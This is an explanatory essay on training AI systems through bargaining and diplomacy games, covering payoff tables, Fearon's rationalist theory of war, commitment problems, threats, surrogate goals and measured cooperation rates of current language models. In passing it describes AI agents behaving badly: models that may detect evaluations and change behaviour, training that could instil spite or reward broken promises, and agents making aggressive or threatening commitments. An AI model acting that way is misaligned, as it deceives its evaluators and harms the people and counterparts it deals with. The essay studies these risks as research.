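# Diplomacy and negotiation as training environments for AI systems that must avoid conflict

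## What is being proposed, and what do its terms mean?

Some researchers propose training AI systems on bargaining, diplomacy and other tasks in which the parties' interests partly overlap, so that the systems learn to reach deals and avoid conflicts that harm everyone. The proposal is a reaction to AI research's focus on chess, Go and two-player poker, the games that made it well known. These games are zero-sum, so any gain to one player is an equal loss to the other. A system trained only on them has no practice with situations in which both sides could gain. AI systems that buy, sell, schedule or negotiate on people's behalf will routinely face such situations.

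### Where the proposal comes from

In *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*, a 2017 article in MIT Technology Review, MIT professor Iyad Rahwan observed that "most human interaction is not zero sum" and called this a "blind spot" of ambitious AI projects. His remark drew on *Cooperating with machines*, a study in which Rahwan, Jacob Crandall of Brigham Young University and others had people and algorithms play simple games together. At first, people and machines cooperated less often than people did among themselves. The gap roughly closed when the researchers let both sides send messages before a game, chosen from 19 phrases such as "Give me another chance". Pairs of machines scored best on average because they cooperated more reliably and never lied. These results were encouraging, though the games were tiny. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, then director of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence,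 suggested Risk or Diplomacy, board games of alliances and bargains, as harder test beds.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed a research programme to address this complaint. They called for training environments in which cooperative capabilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". To estimate how much researchers focus on pure conflict, they sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", which is a rough method. They found that about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

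Dafoe, the computer scientist Kate Larson and four others then published a shorter comment in *Nature* in 2021. Its boldest claim, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), is that research on other kinds of AI will probably not produce cooperative intelligence as a side effect. If a generally capable model bargains well without special practice, there is much less reason to build new environments to teach the skill.

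### Four small games

A payoff table lists what each player gets from each combination of moves. In these tables, Ann picks the row, Ben picks the column, and Ann's payoff comes first. If each lays down a coin, and Ann wins when the faces match and Ben wins when they differ, they are playing a zero-sum game.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

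The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so Ann and Ben have nothing to gain by negotiating. If they were instead driving toward each other on a narrow road, they would be in a game of common interest, because all that matters is that both keep left or both keep right.

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agents with the same goal can still fail to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls this miscoordination and uses "conflict" only for failures caused by differing goals.

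Mixed-motive games lie between these extremes. The players' interests partly agree and partly clash, and some outcomes are better for everyone than others. *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, gives a classic example. Two friends want to go to a concert together. Ann prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky, but either would rather give in than go alone.

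| | Ben: Bach | Ben: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nothing could make one player better off without making another worse off. Going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together both meet these definitions, but neither definition determines which concert the friends should choose. Bargaining theory tries to answer that question with proposals such as the Nash bargaining solution. In a third equilibrium, each friend chooses at random, with a two-thirds chance of picking their own favourite. They then miss each other more often than they meet, and each averages a payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get by going along to the other's favourite concert.

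The prisoner's dilemma is a harsher mixed-motive game in which two suspects, held in separate cells, can each stay loyal to the other (cooperate) or betray the other (defect).

| | Ben: cooperate | Ben: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann does better by defecting, whatever Ben does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true for Ben, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient. Games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does, are called social dilemmas.

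Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability *p*, and that Ben cooperates until Ann first defects and then always defects. If Ann always cooperates, her expected total is 3/(1 − *p*). If she always defects, she gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is 1/2 or more. But repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate.

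Dafoe and colleagues point to a taxonomy of the simplest games, in which two players have two moves each and only rank the four outcomes. In the overwhelming majority of its 144 distinct games, the players have some interest in common and therefore something to bargain over. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by combining against the third.

In Diplomacy, seven players command the powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for territory, and if one player wins, all the others lose. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the game as a whole is zero-sum but contains mixed-motive games throughout. Players need allies to get far, but allies gain at other players' expense and eventually at each other's. This makes Diplomacy an awkward main example for a proposal about leaving everyone better off, so a variant called Welfare Diplomacy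 changes the scoring.

### How a system learns from a score, and why zero-sum games came first

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in a simulated task and receives a number, the reward. A training program then adjusts the system so that actions followed by higher reward than usual become more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training pushes that policy towards the highest total reward it can find. Nobody has to tell the system how to play, but training takes account only of what affects the reward. If the environment deducts nothing for a broken promise and no other player retaliates, training does not discourage breaking promises.

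Zero-sum games suit this method well because they are easy to score. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, counted a loss as minus one, a draw as zero and a win as one. It is harder to decide what score a trade agreement deserves.

Opponents are also easy to obtain through self-play, in which the system plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Because the copies improve whenever the system does, it always faces an opponent of about its own strength, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as a natural curriculum. Some researchers strengthen this effect by choosing among frozen earlier versions with a probability proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the system's chance of beating that version. The product is 0.25 for an even match but 0.09 for an opponent that the system beats nine times in ten,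 so most practice games are close.

Dafoe and colleagues' own reason is mathematical. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy with the best worst case is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently. In the coin game, that strategy is to choose heads or tails at random, which guarantees Ann an average of zero against any opponent, even one she has never seen. If there are several equilibria, it does not matter which one each player has in mind.

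None of this holds in the concert game. If Ann follows the Bach equilibrium while Ben follows the Stravinsky one, both get nothing. Self-play can hide this problem because copies of one system tend to settle on the same equilibrium. If two companies each trained a system this way, one system might settle on Bach and the other on Stravinsky. Both would score perfectly in self-play but get nothing when paired with each other.

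Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the older work has been useful, since counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from poker research, later improved algorithms for mixed-motive games. But they object that problems of trust and commitment arise only where motives are mixed, so a system cannot encounter them by playing chess. They also argue that timing matters, because cooperation depends on established norms and precedents, and AI systems already in use may lock in bad ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* argues against concentrating on games of pure common interest, because companies already have commercial reasons to make agents work well in teams and the harder problems lie where interests diverge.

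A mixed-motive environment does not teach cooperation just by making it possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, and against a fixed opponent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection always scores higher. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models this way on three social dilemmas. The models initially tended to cooperate, but the training made them play greedily in all three.

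The proposal has nevertheless gained advocates. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, present training against a varied set of other players as a scalable path to cooperative behaviour. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), three researchers at Amazon Web Services, make the most direct recent statement of the proposal in *Same Method, Different Task*. They start from the fact that language models learn by predicting text, and a predictor can describe a quarrel accurately without having anything to lose in it. They say researchers use existing mixed-motive environments to evaluate agents but should use them to train agents, with consequences that carry forward, such as damage to an agent's reputation. This is too sweeping as a description of the whole field, given the two training studies just mentioned. Downes and colleagues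 also have a different goal from most people who worry about conflict. They want simulated societies that resemble human ones, and would count it a success if training produced free riders and punishers in human-like proportions.

### Measurement, skill and inclination

Advocates of these environments tend to make three claims together: that the environments measure cooperation, that they build the skill for it, and that they instil the inclination to use that skill. If training raises a model's score in a bargaining game, that is good evidence of skill at the game but weak evidence of inclination, because the score would also rise if the model had learned to spot when it could betray others without being punished. Both inferences assume that the game measures what it is supposed to.

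The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Tilli, gives several good reasons to doubt that last point. The classic games are very simple, and they are so famous that a language model's training data probably includes discussions of them. Small changes in wording can also change its behaviour substantially. A model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own goals, in which case a more competent successor might not cooperate. It may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. In more elaborate scenarios, it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Tilli would rather test one property at a time, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment that has become disadvantageous.

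A pilot study by Downes and colleagues shows how measuring conduct alone can mislead. They placed 540 agents, built on three language models, in groups of four that drew supplies from a shared stock over eight periods. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, used up 20 per period, and dropped out if the reserve ran dry, so it had to draw about 14 units per period to survive. The instructions described a common resource, but the program granted every request in full and no agent's draw could hurt another, so restraint helped nobody. Between 22% and 32% of these agents still went bankrupt, depending on the model. When the researchers later asked the survivors how much they would take at each level of consumption by the others, none chose the maximum at every level. Somebody who looked only at the agents' conduct would have recorded admirable self-restraint. Downes and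 colleagues, who disclose the flaw themselves, read the result as a sign that the models followed the story in their instructions and ignored the actual payoffs, but they call this only suggestive.

Dafoe and colleagues develop the claim about skill furthest. They break skill down into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. A cooperative capability is the ability to find, make and sustain deals that serve shared goals, and practice in the right environment could plausibly improve it. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) introduces a possible environment, a game of territorial conquest in which players negotiate as they fight. It reports on more than 1,100 games, some with one human against three AI opponents, and shows that interventions on how language-model agents negotiated improved their performance.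 But agents perform well in this game by conquering territory, so if unreliability helps them win, training them to win will teach it. The human players were less reliable partners than the AI agents and made simpler deals. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns its applicants that many cooperative capabilities are dual-use. For example, an agent that models its counterpart's preferences well can use that knowledge to find a trade that suits both sides or to choose the most harmful threat.

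A cooperative disposition, which researchers often call a "propensity", is the tendency to use cooperative skills when selfish action would also benefit the agent. It differs from plain altruism. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* points out that an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma invites exploitation, and that few people would want it to represent them. The disposition worth having produces mutual benefit even when exploiters are present.

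The argument that training environments shape dispositions is made most explicitly about harmful ones. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. In a zero-sum game, hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself, so training might instil a desire to hurt opponents as a proxy for helping oneself, and that desire could persist in settings where hurting others doesn't help. Scoring by rank has a similar effect in any game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* gives the example of a player who can secretly lower an opponent's score by 100 points without affecting its own. A player judged on points has no reason to do this, but one judged on final standing should always do it, and should even give up a few points of its own for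 the chance.

Macé and colleagues therefore suggest replacing zero-sum games in training with tasks that demand the same capabilities, and selecting models on absolute instead of relative performance. They are not confident that this would work, because nobody can yet reliably predict which motives a training process will produce. They also would not accept every mixed-motive game as a replacement. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The players share an interest in avoiding a crash, which is the worst outcome for both, but if one driver seems willing to crash, the other has reason to swerve. Macé and colleagues think that many games of this type could select for spite too, because a spiteful agent's threats are easier to believe.

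## Why do agents fight when a deal would suit them both?

Fighting uses up lives, money or time, whoever wins. If two countries go to war over a province and end up splitting it two to one, both would have done better to draw the same border without the war. The same is true of companies that spend years in court over a patent and could have settled on the same terms at the start. So when two able negotiators fail to find a deal that both prefer to a fight, something specific must have stopped them, and an agent meant to avoid conflict has to be able to handle that obstacle.

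The standard account comes from a political science paper, James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon set aside irrational leaders and leaders who let others bear the losses, and asked why two rational parties would ever fight a war whose losses they bear themselves. Both could gain more by agreeing, so the fact that each expected to gain from war doesn't explain why they fought. Fearon found three logically sound explanations. The parties may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal, or the prize may be indivisible. He found the third less compelling.

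### A dispute over a prize of 100

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. These fallback values are the disagreement point. They add up to 80, because the fight destroys 20. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 therefore beats fighting for both sides.

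Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range and proves that one exists under three broad conditions: there is a true probability that each side would win, neither side is risk-seeking, and the prize is divisible. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined costs of fighting, so it is narrow when those costs are low, but it exists whenever they are above zero.

The Nash bargaining solution selects one deal from the range, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If A's share is *x*, the product is (*x* − 50)(70 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 60, where each side gains 10. John Nash derived this rule in 1950 from four axioms, which Clifton (2020) lists in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems:

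- Pareto optimality: the selected deal is Pareto-efficient.
- Symmetry: if the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Invariance to rescaling: doubling all of A's payoffs, or adding 7 to each of them, does not change which deal the rule selects.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the rule would not have selected changes nothing. If a law forbade giving A more than 65, the answer would still be 60.

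Only Nash's rule satisfies all four, provided the parties can also reach any average of two possible outcomes, for instance by drawing lots. The parties reach the same deal in a model of haggling where they take turns making offers and are very patient.

However, the rule starts from what each side would get in a fight, so it favours the side with less to fear from one, and the split it gives is not necessarily just. If A found a way to make B lose 20 by fighting instead of 10, B's fallback would drop from 30 to 20 and A's share would rise from 60 to 65. An agent trained against opponents who always accept the Nash solution could learn to make fighting worse for them.

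### Private information

So far, B has known how strong A is. Now suppose A may be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, and B knows only the probability *q* that A is strong. B makes one offer, which A accepts if it at least matches A's fallback. If A is strong, a fight gives A an expected 70 and B an expected 10.

| B's offer to A | If A has a 0.6 chance | If A has a 0.8 chance | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
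| 50 | A accepts, B keeps 50 | A fights, B expects 10 | 50 − 40*q* |
| 70 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | A accepts, B keeps 30 | 30 |

The low offer is better for B whenever *q* is below 0.5. If *q* is 0.3, for example, B averages 38 with the low offer and 30 with the safe one, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 30% chance of war. If war comes, both sides would have preferred any deal that gave the strong A between 70 and 90. B still made the right choice given what it knew, and an observer with the same information could not have known in advance whether there would be a war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that wars in general are unpredictable in this way. In his view, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and when they hold, chance determines whether a particular war breaks out.

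A cannot convince B that it is strong just by saying so. If B offered 70 whenever A claimed to be strong, a weaker A would make the same claim, so B would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that in a one-offer game like this, announcements that have no direct effect on payoffs change neither the offer nor the risk of war, at least when the side making the offer does not randomise. He illustrates the problem with July 1914. Germany's secretary of state wrote that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

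A signal is more believable if it requires a sacrifice that a weaker party would not have made. States mobilise troops or stake their leaders' reputations for this reason, but these actions can themselves bring war closer. Hard evidence can reveal plans that the other side could then counter. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia expected to win easily, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not explain its confidence without giving away how it planned to fight. In the worked dispute, if a strong A showed B its plans and this reduced A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7, A's fallback would fall from 70 to 60.

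A better procedure than a single offer can help, but only up to a point. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a buyer and a seller haggling over one object. Their theorem assumes that each side privately knows what the object is worth to it and cares only about its average gain. It also assumes that the two values are independent, that each could fall anywhere in a continuous range, and that the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a sale makes sense. Under these conditions, no procedure can meet all of the following requirements:

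- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
- Each side acts in its own interest, given what it privately knows.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money.

In the textbook case, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Even the best procedure then produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, so some worthwhile deals fail even between flawless negotiators. When both sides' values are private, as they are in many bargaining experiments with AI, a failed deal is therefore not always evidence of bad bargaining, and agents in training may be unable to close every worthwhile deal.

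A deal is easier to reach when everybody knows that it is worthwhile. Clifton describes a result by Fey and Ramsay (2011) about disputes in which the costs of war are known but each side's strength is private. A settlement that always prevents war exists only if those costs are large enough, because it has to satisfy the strongest opponent that each side might be facing. In the worked dispute, a mediator could propose 70 for A. Even a strong A would accept, and B would do no worse than by fighting. If fighting cost each side only 5, a strong A would insist on 75, leaving B with 25. B could expect 35 − 20*q* from a fight, so it would refuse the 25 whenever *q* is below 0.5.

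Clifton doubts that being rational would be enough for AI systems to escape these difficulties. The mediator's calculation assumes that both sides agree on how likely each kind of opponent is and how strength affects the chance of victory. If they disagree, they have to bargain over those estimates before they can bargain over the deal. A third party whom both trust could supply the estimates, but the two sides would first have to agree on who that should be.

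### Promises that will not hold

Sometimes both sides know everything relevant and still fight, because one of them will have reason to break the deal later. Suppose A and B have a prize of 100 to divide in each of two years, and the winner of a war in the first year takes both prizes. A has a 0.2 chance of winning this year but will have a 0.9 chance next year. Each side still loses 10 by fighting, and A makes the demands. If B fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If B waits, it can expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting next year, so A will be able to demand everything then. Even if A offers B all of this year's prize, B gets only 100, so B attacks.

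Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 160 over the two years and left A with 40, since A can expect only 30 from the war. But A would have to hand over 60 next year, when it will no longer have any reason to. Fearon uses a more general model of this kind to explain preventive war. The declining side fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. One remedy is for the rising side to give up some of the sources of its new strength, as European states sometimes did when they let their rivals make matching territorial gains.

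An advantage in striking first has a similar effect. Suppose that in the original dispute A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B does. To prevent an attack, a deal must then give A at least 65 and B at least 45, which adds up to 110 when there is only 100 to share. Repeating the game may not help either, because a party destroyed by the first attack cannot retaliate later. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare in practice, and that first-strike advantages more often narrow the bargaining range, which worsens the other problems.

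Indivisible prizes also create a commitment problem. If A and B were fighting over a throne that only one of them can occupy, they could draw lots and give A a 0.6 chance. A would then expect 60 and B 40, which is 10 more each than they would get by fighting. Clifton describes a version in which two countries consult a war simulator they both trust and then honour its result. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing by keeping its word and can expect 30 by fighting. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisibility should count as a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation of war.

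AI systems might be able to make commitments that states cannot. Clifton cites a 2004 construction by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's code. The program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate even in a single round, and neither can gain by switching to another. But reading code may not be enough because, as Clifton points out, a robot's program might output "cooperate" while its arm presses the button for "defect". AI systems also lack some of the ways people show their intentions, such as visible anger.

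### When both sides are trying to be fair

Two agents can fail to agree even if neither hides anything or wants to cheat. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a lopsided version of the concert game. If both players choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. An agent that wants the largest total will choose Bach, because the payoffs add up to 5 rather than 4. An agent that wants the most for whoever gets less will choose Stravinsky. If the players want to maximize the product of their payoffs, as in the Nash solution, they should toss a coin that both can see. This gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. Each of these principles is respectable, but if one agent insists on Bach and the other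 on Stravinsky, both get nothing.

In the original concert game, the payoffs were symmetric, so every impartial principle recommended tossing a coin. When the payoffs are asymmetric, impartial principles no longer all recommend this, a problem that self-play would again hide.

Stastny and colleagues tested this with two learning methods that usually lead to cooperation. Agents that had trained separately typically cooperated when paired in two social dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome. In two lopsided games, they did somewhat worse when they shared a principle of fairness and much worse when they did not. Some agents also mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating. In a coin-collecting game, for example, one agent punished the other for trying to even out an unequal arrangement.

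The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again at random from its own set. Coordination now failed only when the two sets had no principle in common. But flexible agents could be exploited. When one met an agent that would accept only the more equal outcome, they always ended up with that outcome. Companies therefore have a reason to send stubborn negotiators, and if they all do, the original problem returns. Stastny and colleagues consider this tradeoff between coordinating and avoiding exploitation fundamental. Their agents had an easier task than real negotiators would, since they knew each other's payoffs exactly and the researchers supplied the list of principles.

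### Threats, and how to make them harmless

A threat is an offer to refrain from doing harm if a demand is met, and carrying out the threat usually hurts both sides. In Clifton's example, a threatener demands something from a target. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, a rational threatener has no reason to carry out the threat, because it would lose 2 and gain nothing. The target can anticipate this and ignore the threat, unless the threatener has a reputation to protect or has committed in advance to carrying it out.

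Committing in advance is dangerous when both sides can do it. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each wants to do it first. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes how two AI systems could fall into this trap. Each commits a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before it can see that the other has done the same. They could instead make commitments that lapse if the two demands clash, but each may fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more. Being able to read each other's code helps agents verify peaceful commitments, but it also lets them make aggressive commitments visible, which those commitments need to be effective.

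One proposal is to accept that threats will happen and make them harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and if the agent refuses and she does it, Bob is unharmed. Stopping Alice from burning money is a surrogate goal, which Bob gives his agent only to draw threats away from what he really values. In Clifton's version, carrying out the surrogate threat hurts the threatener slightly less than carrying out the original one, so the threatener prefers it. The table gives the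 target's real payoff first and the threatener's second.

| | Threaten the real goal | Threaten the surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target's agent gives in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target's agent refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

The arrangement works only if the agent treats the harmless 0 in the middle column as a loss of 10. If it refused surrogate threats more readily than real ones, Alice would go back to the advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way on 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and an equally costly surrogate one. Simply instructing the model to do so worked poorly. Training it further on matched examples and using three separate prompts both worked much better, and about equally well. The prompts had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding real one, and respond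 to the translation without knowing that the original was harmless. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. The tests covered only the target's behavior, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal, and the further training used GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models.

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call safe Pareto improvements. For example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each sends a delegate to decide whether to demand it or yield. If both demand it, their armies fight and each country gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if both yield, each gets 1. Suppose the countries agree to leave their armies at home, and each tells its delegate to treat a clash of demands as still worth −3. The delegates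 face the same payoffs as before, so they should bargain as they would have done. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

This improvement is "safe" because both countries end up at least as well off, whatever the delegates would have done. The countries therefore don't have to predict how the delegates will play, or agree on what is fair. They must assume, however, that the delegates treat games with the same structure alike, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones.

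The main objection is that making conflict harmless may lead the parties to demand more. The delegates still behave as if a clash were terrible, but the people who choose and instruct them know it isn't, so they have a reason to send tougher delegates. The other side can foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni's agenda compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. One reply is to agree only with a party that would have made the same demands if its counterpart had refused the arrangement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions each agent would then choose to join. But the proof requires each agent to verify what the other would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is far beyond what anyone can currently do with a language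 model.

The parties may also prefer different safe improvements, which gives them something new to bargain over. Even if an arrangement is better than the parties' default way of bargaining, it may not be better than every alternative they could have chosen, a problem Oesterheld calls the justification gap. DiGiovanni still expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but he sees a danger that they or their developers will rule out such improvements by committing to something too early. He reports informally that current models reason poorly about the subject, even with plenty of background material.

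### What an agent would have to practise

Together, these causes of conflict require much more of a training environment than an opportunity to split a sum of money. To avoid costly conflict without simply surrendering, an agent would have to learn to:

1. Work out its own fallback and estimate the other side's. It can practise this only where conflict is possible and costs it something.
2. Make offers without knowing how strong the other side is, and judge when a better price is not worth the risk of a fight.
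3. Give the other side information that it can check, and discount claims that anyone in the other side's position would make.
4. Notice which promises the other side will later have reason to break, and redesign the deal, for example by exchanging things in stages or limiting a rising party's new advantage. This requires an environment in which the balance of power changes during play.
5. Use side payments, linked issues or lotteries when the prize itself does not divide.
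6. Recognise a partner who has a different idea of fairness, without mistaking that partner for a cheat or giving way to everyone who is stubborn. Some of its partners must have trained separately from it.
7. Respond to threats without inviting more of them, and avoid irrevocable commitments until it knows what the other side has committed to.

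## How do today's models behave in disputes without such training?

How much diplomacy and negotiation practice a model needs depends on what it can already do. A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually by having it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Developers mostly use post-training to make models helpful and obedient, but it can also change how a model treats an opponent.

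### Repeated dilemmas

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games, over 51,906 trials. The models scored similarly on competition and coordination but differed widely in how often they cooperated. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than its size or reasoning ability.

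Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Ann and Ben's and lasts ten rounds. The prompt gives the number of rounds and labels the moves with neutral letters, because a word like "cooperate" could sway a model. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a purely selfish player defects then. Because cooperating in round nine can't prevent that defection, the same player has no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. Yet people often cooperate early on, and 10–20% still do so in the last round. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

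| | Overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for as long as its opponent could retaliate and then always defected. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Affonso takes this as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake, though he concedes that it may simply not have reasoned backwards from the last round. The table also suggests that the 57% partly reflects how its opponents played. A player that returns cooperation 92.8% of the time and forgives defection 4.5% of the time would cooperate in 57% of last rounds if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine.

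The opponents also differed between models. Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and only once per combination. The remaining 16 models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. This difference hardly matters for GPT-5 Nano, which defected whatever its opponent did, but it could matter when comparing other models. Affonso reports that Anthropic's leading models cooperated about 30 points more than its cheaper Haiku models, and suggests that cooperation grows with a model's capacity. The Haiku models faced different opponents, which could also explain the gap.

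Cooperation also changed from one model generation to the next. It fell from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% across OpenAI's "Mini" models and rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8% across Google's "Flash" models. A firm that upgrades its negotiating agent could therefore end up with one that behaves very differently. The firm also can't judge how hard a model will bargain from how much it cooperates in a dilemma. In bargaining games, the models Affonso paired with each other demanded between 32% and 51% of the total, regardless of how cooperative they were elsewhere.

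Ten rounds may be too few to show the long-term effect of a habit of retaliation. Suppose two copies of a model with Opus 4.6's habits play each other, and each responds only to the other's last move. If each cooperates with probability *c* in one round, each will cooperate with probability 0.928*c* + 0.045(1 − *c*) in the next. Starting from full cooperation, the rate falls to about 59% by round ten and eventually settles near 38%. It falls because each copy occasionally defects unprovoked, and the other almost always defects in response.

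Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CoopShift*, studied much longer games, of 200 rounds. For each of seven families of small open models, they compared the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version further trained on preferences or rewards. Each of the 21 versions played copies of itself in seven social dilemmas. The prompt put the chance of another round at 99%, so players had reason to consider future payoffs. The researchers varied whether players could see the previous two rounds or the previous forty.

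The trained models cooperated less when they saw more past rounds. In the six games where the choice was simply whether to cooperate, showing them forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and about 11 after the further training. The extra drop after the further training was small enough to be due to chance. In the base models, cooperation fell by about 1 point on average, though it rose slightly in five of the seven families.

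This is evidence that ordinary post-training can weaken cooperation over a long relationship, but it doesn't mean base models are better cooperators. In one game, a player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. Base models did this in about 54% of rounds, whether the benefit was 2.4 times what they gave up or only 1.1 times. A player that ignores the payoffs will probably also ignore the history, and its cooperation may be closer to chance than to goodwill. The trained models did this far less often, in about 9% to 16% of rounds. In several other games, their cooperation also fell faster than the base models' as cooperating required a larger sacrifice.

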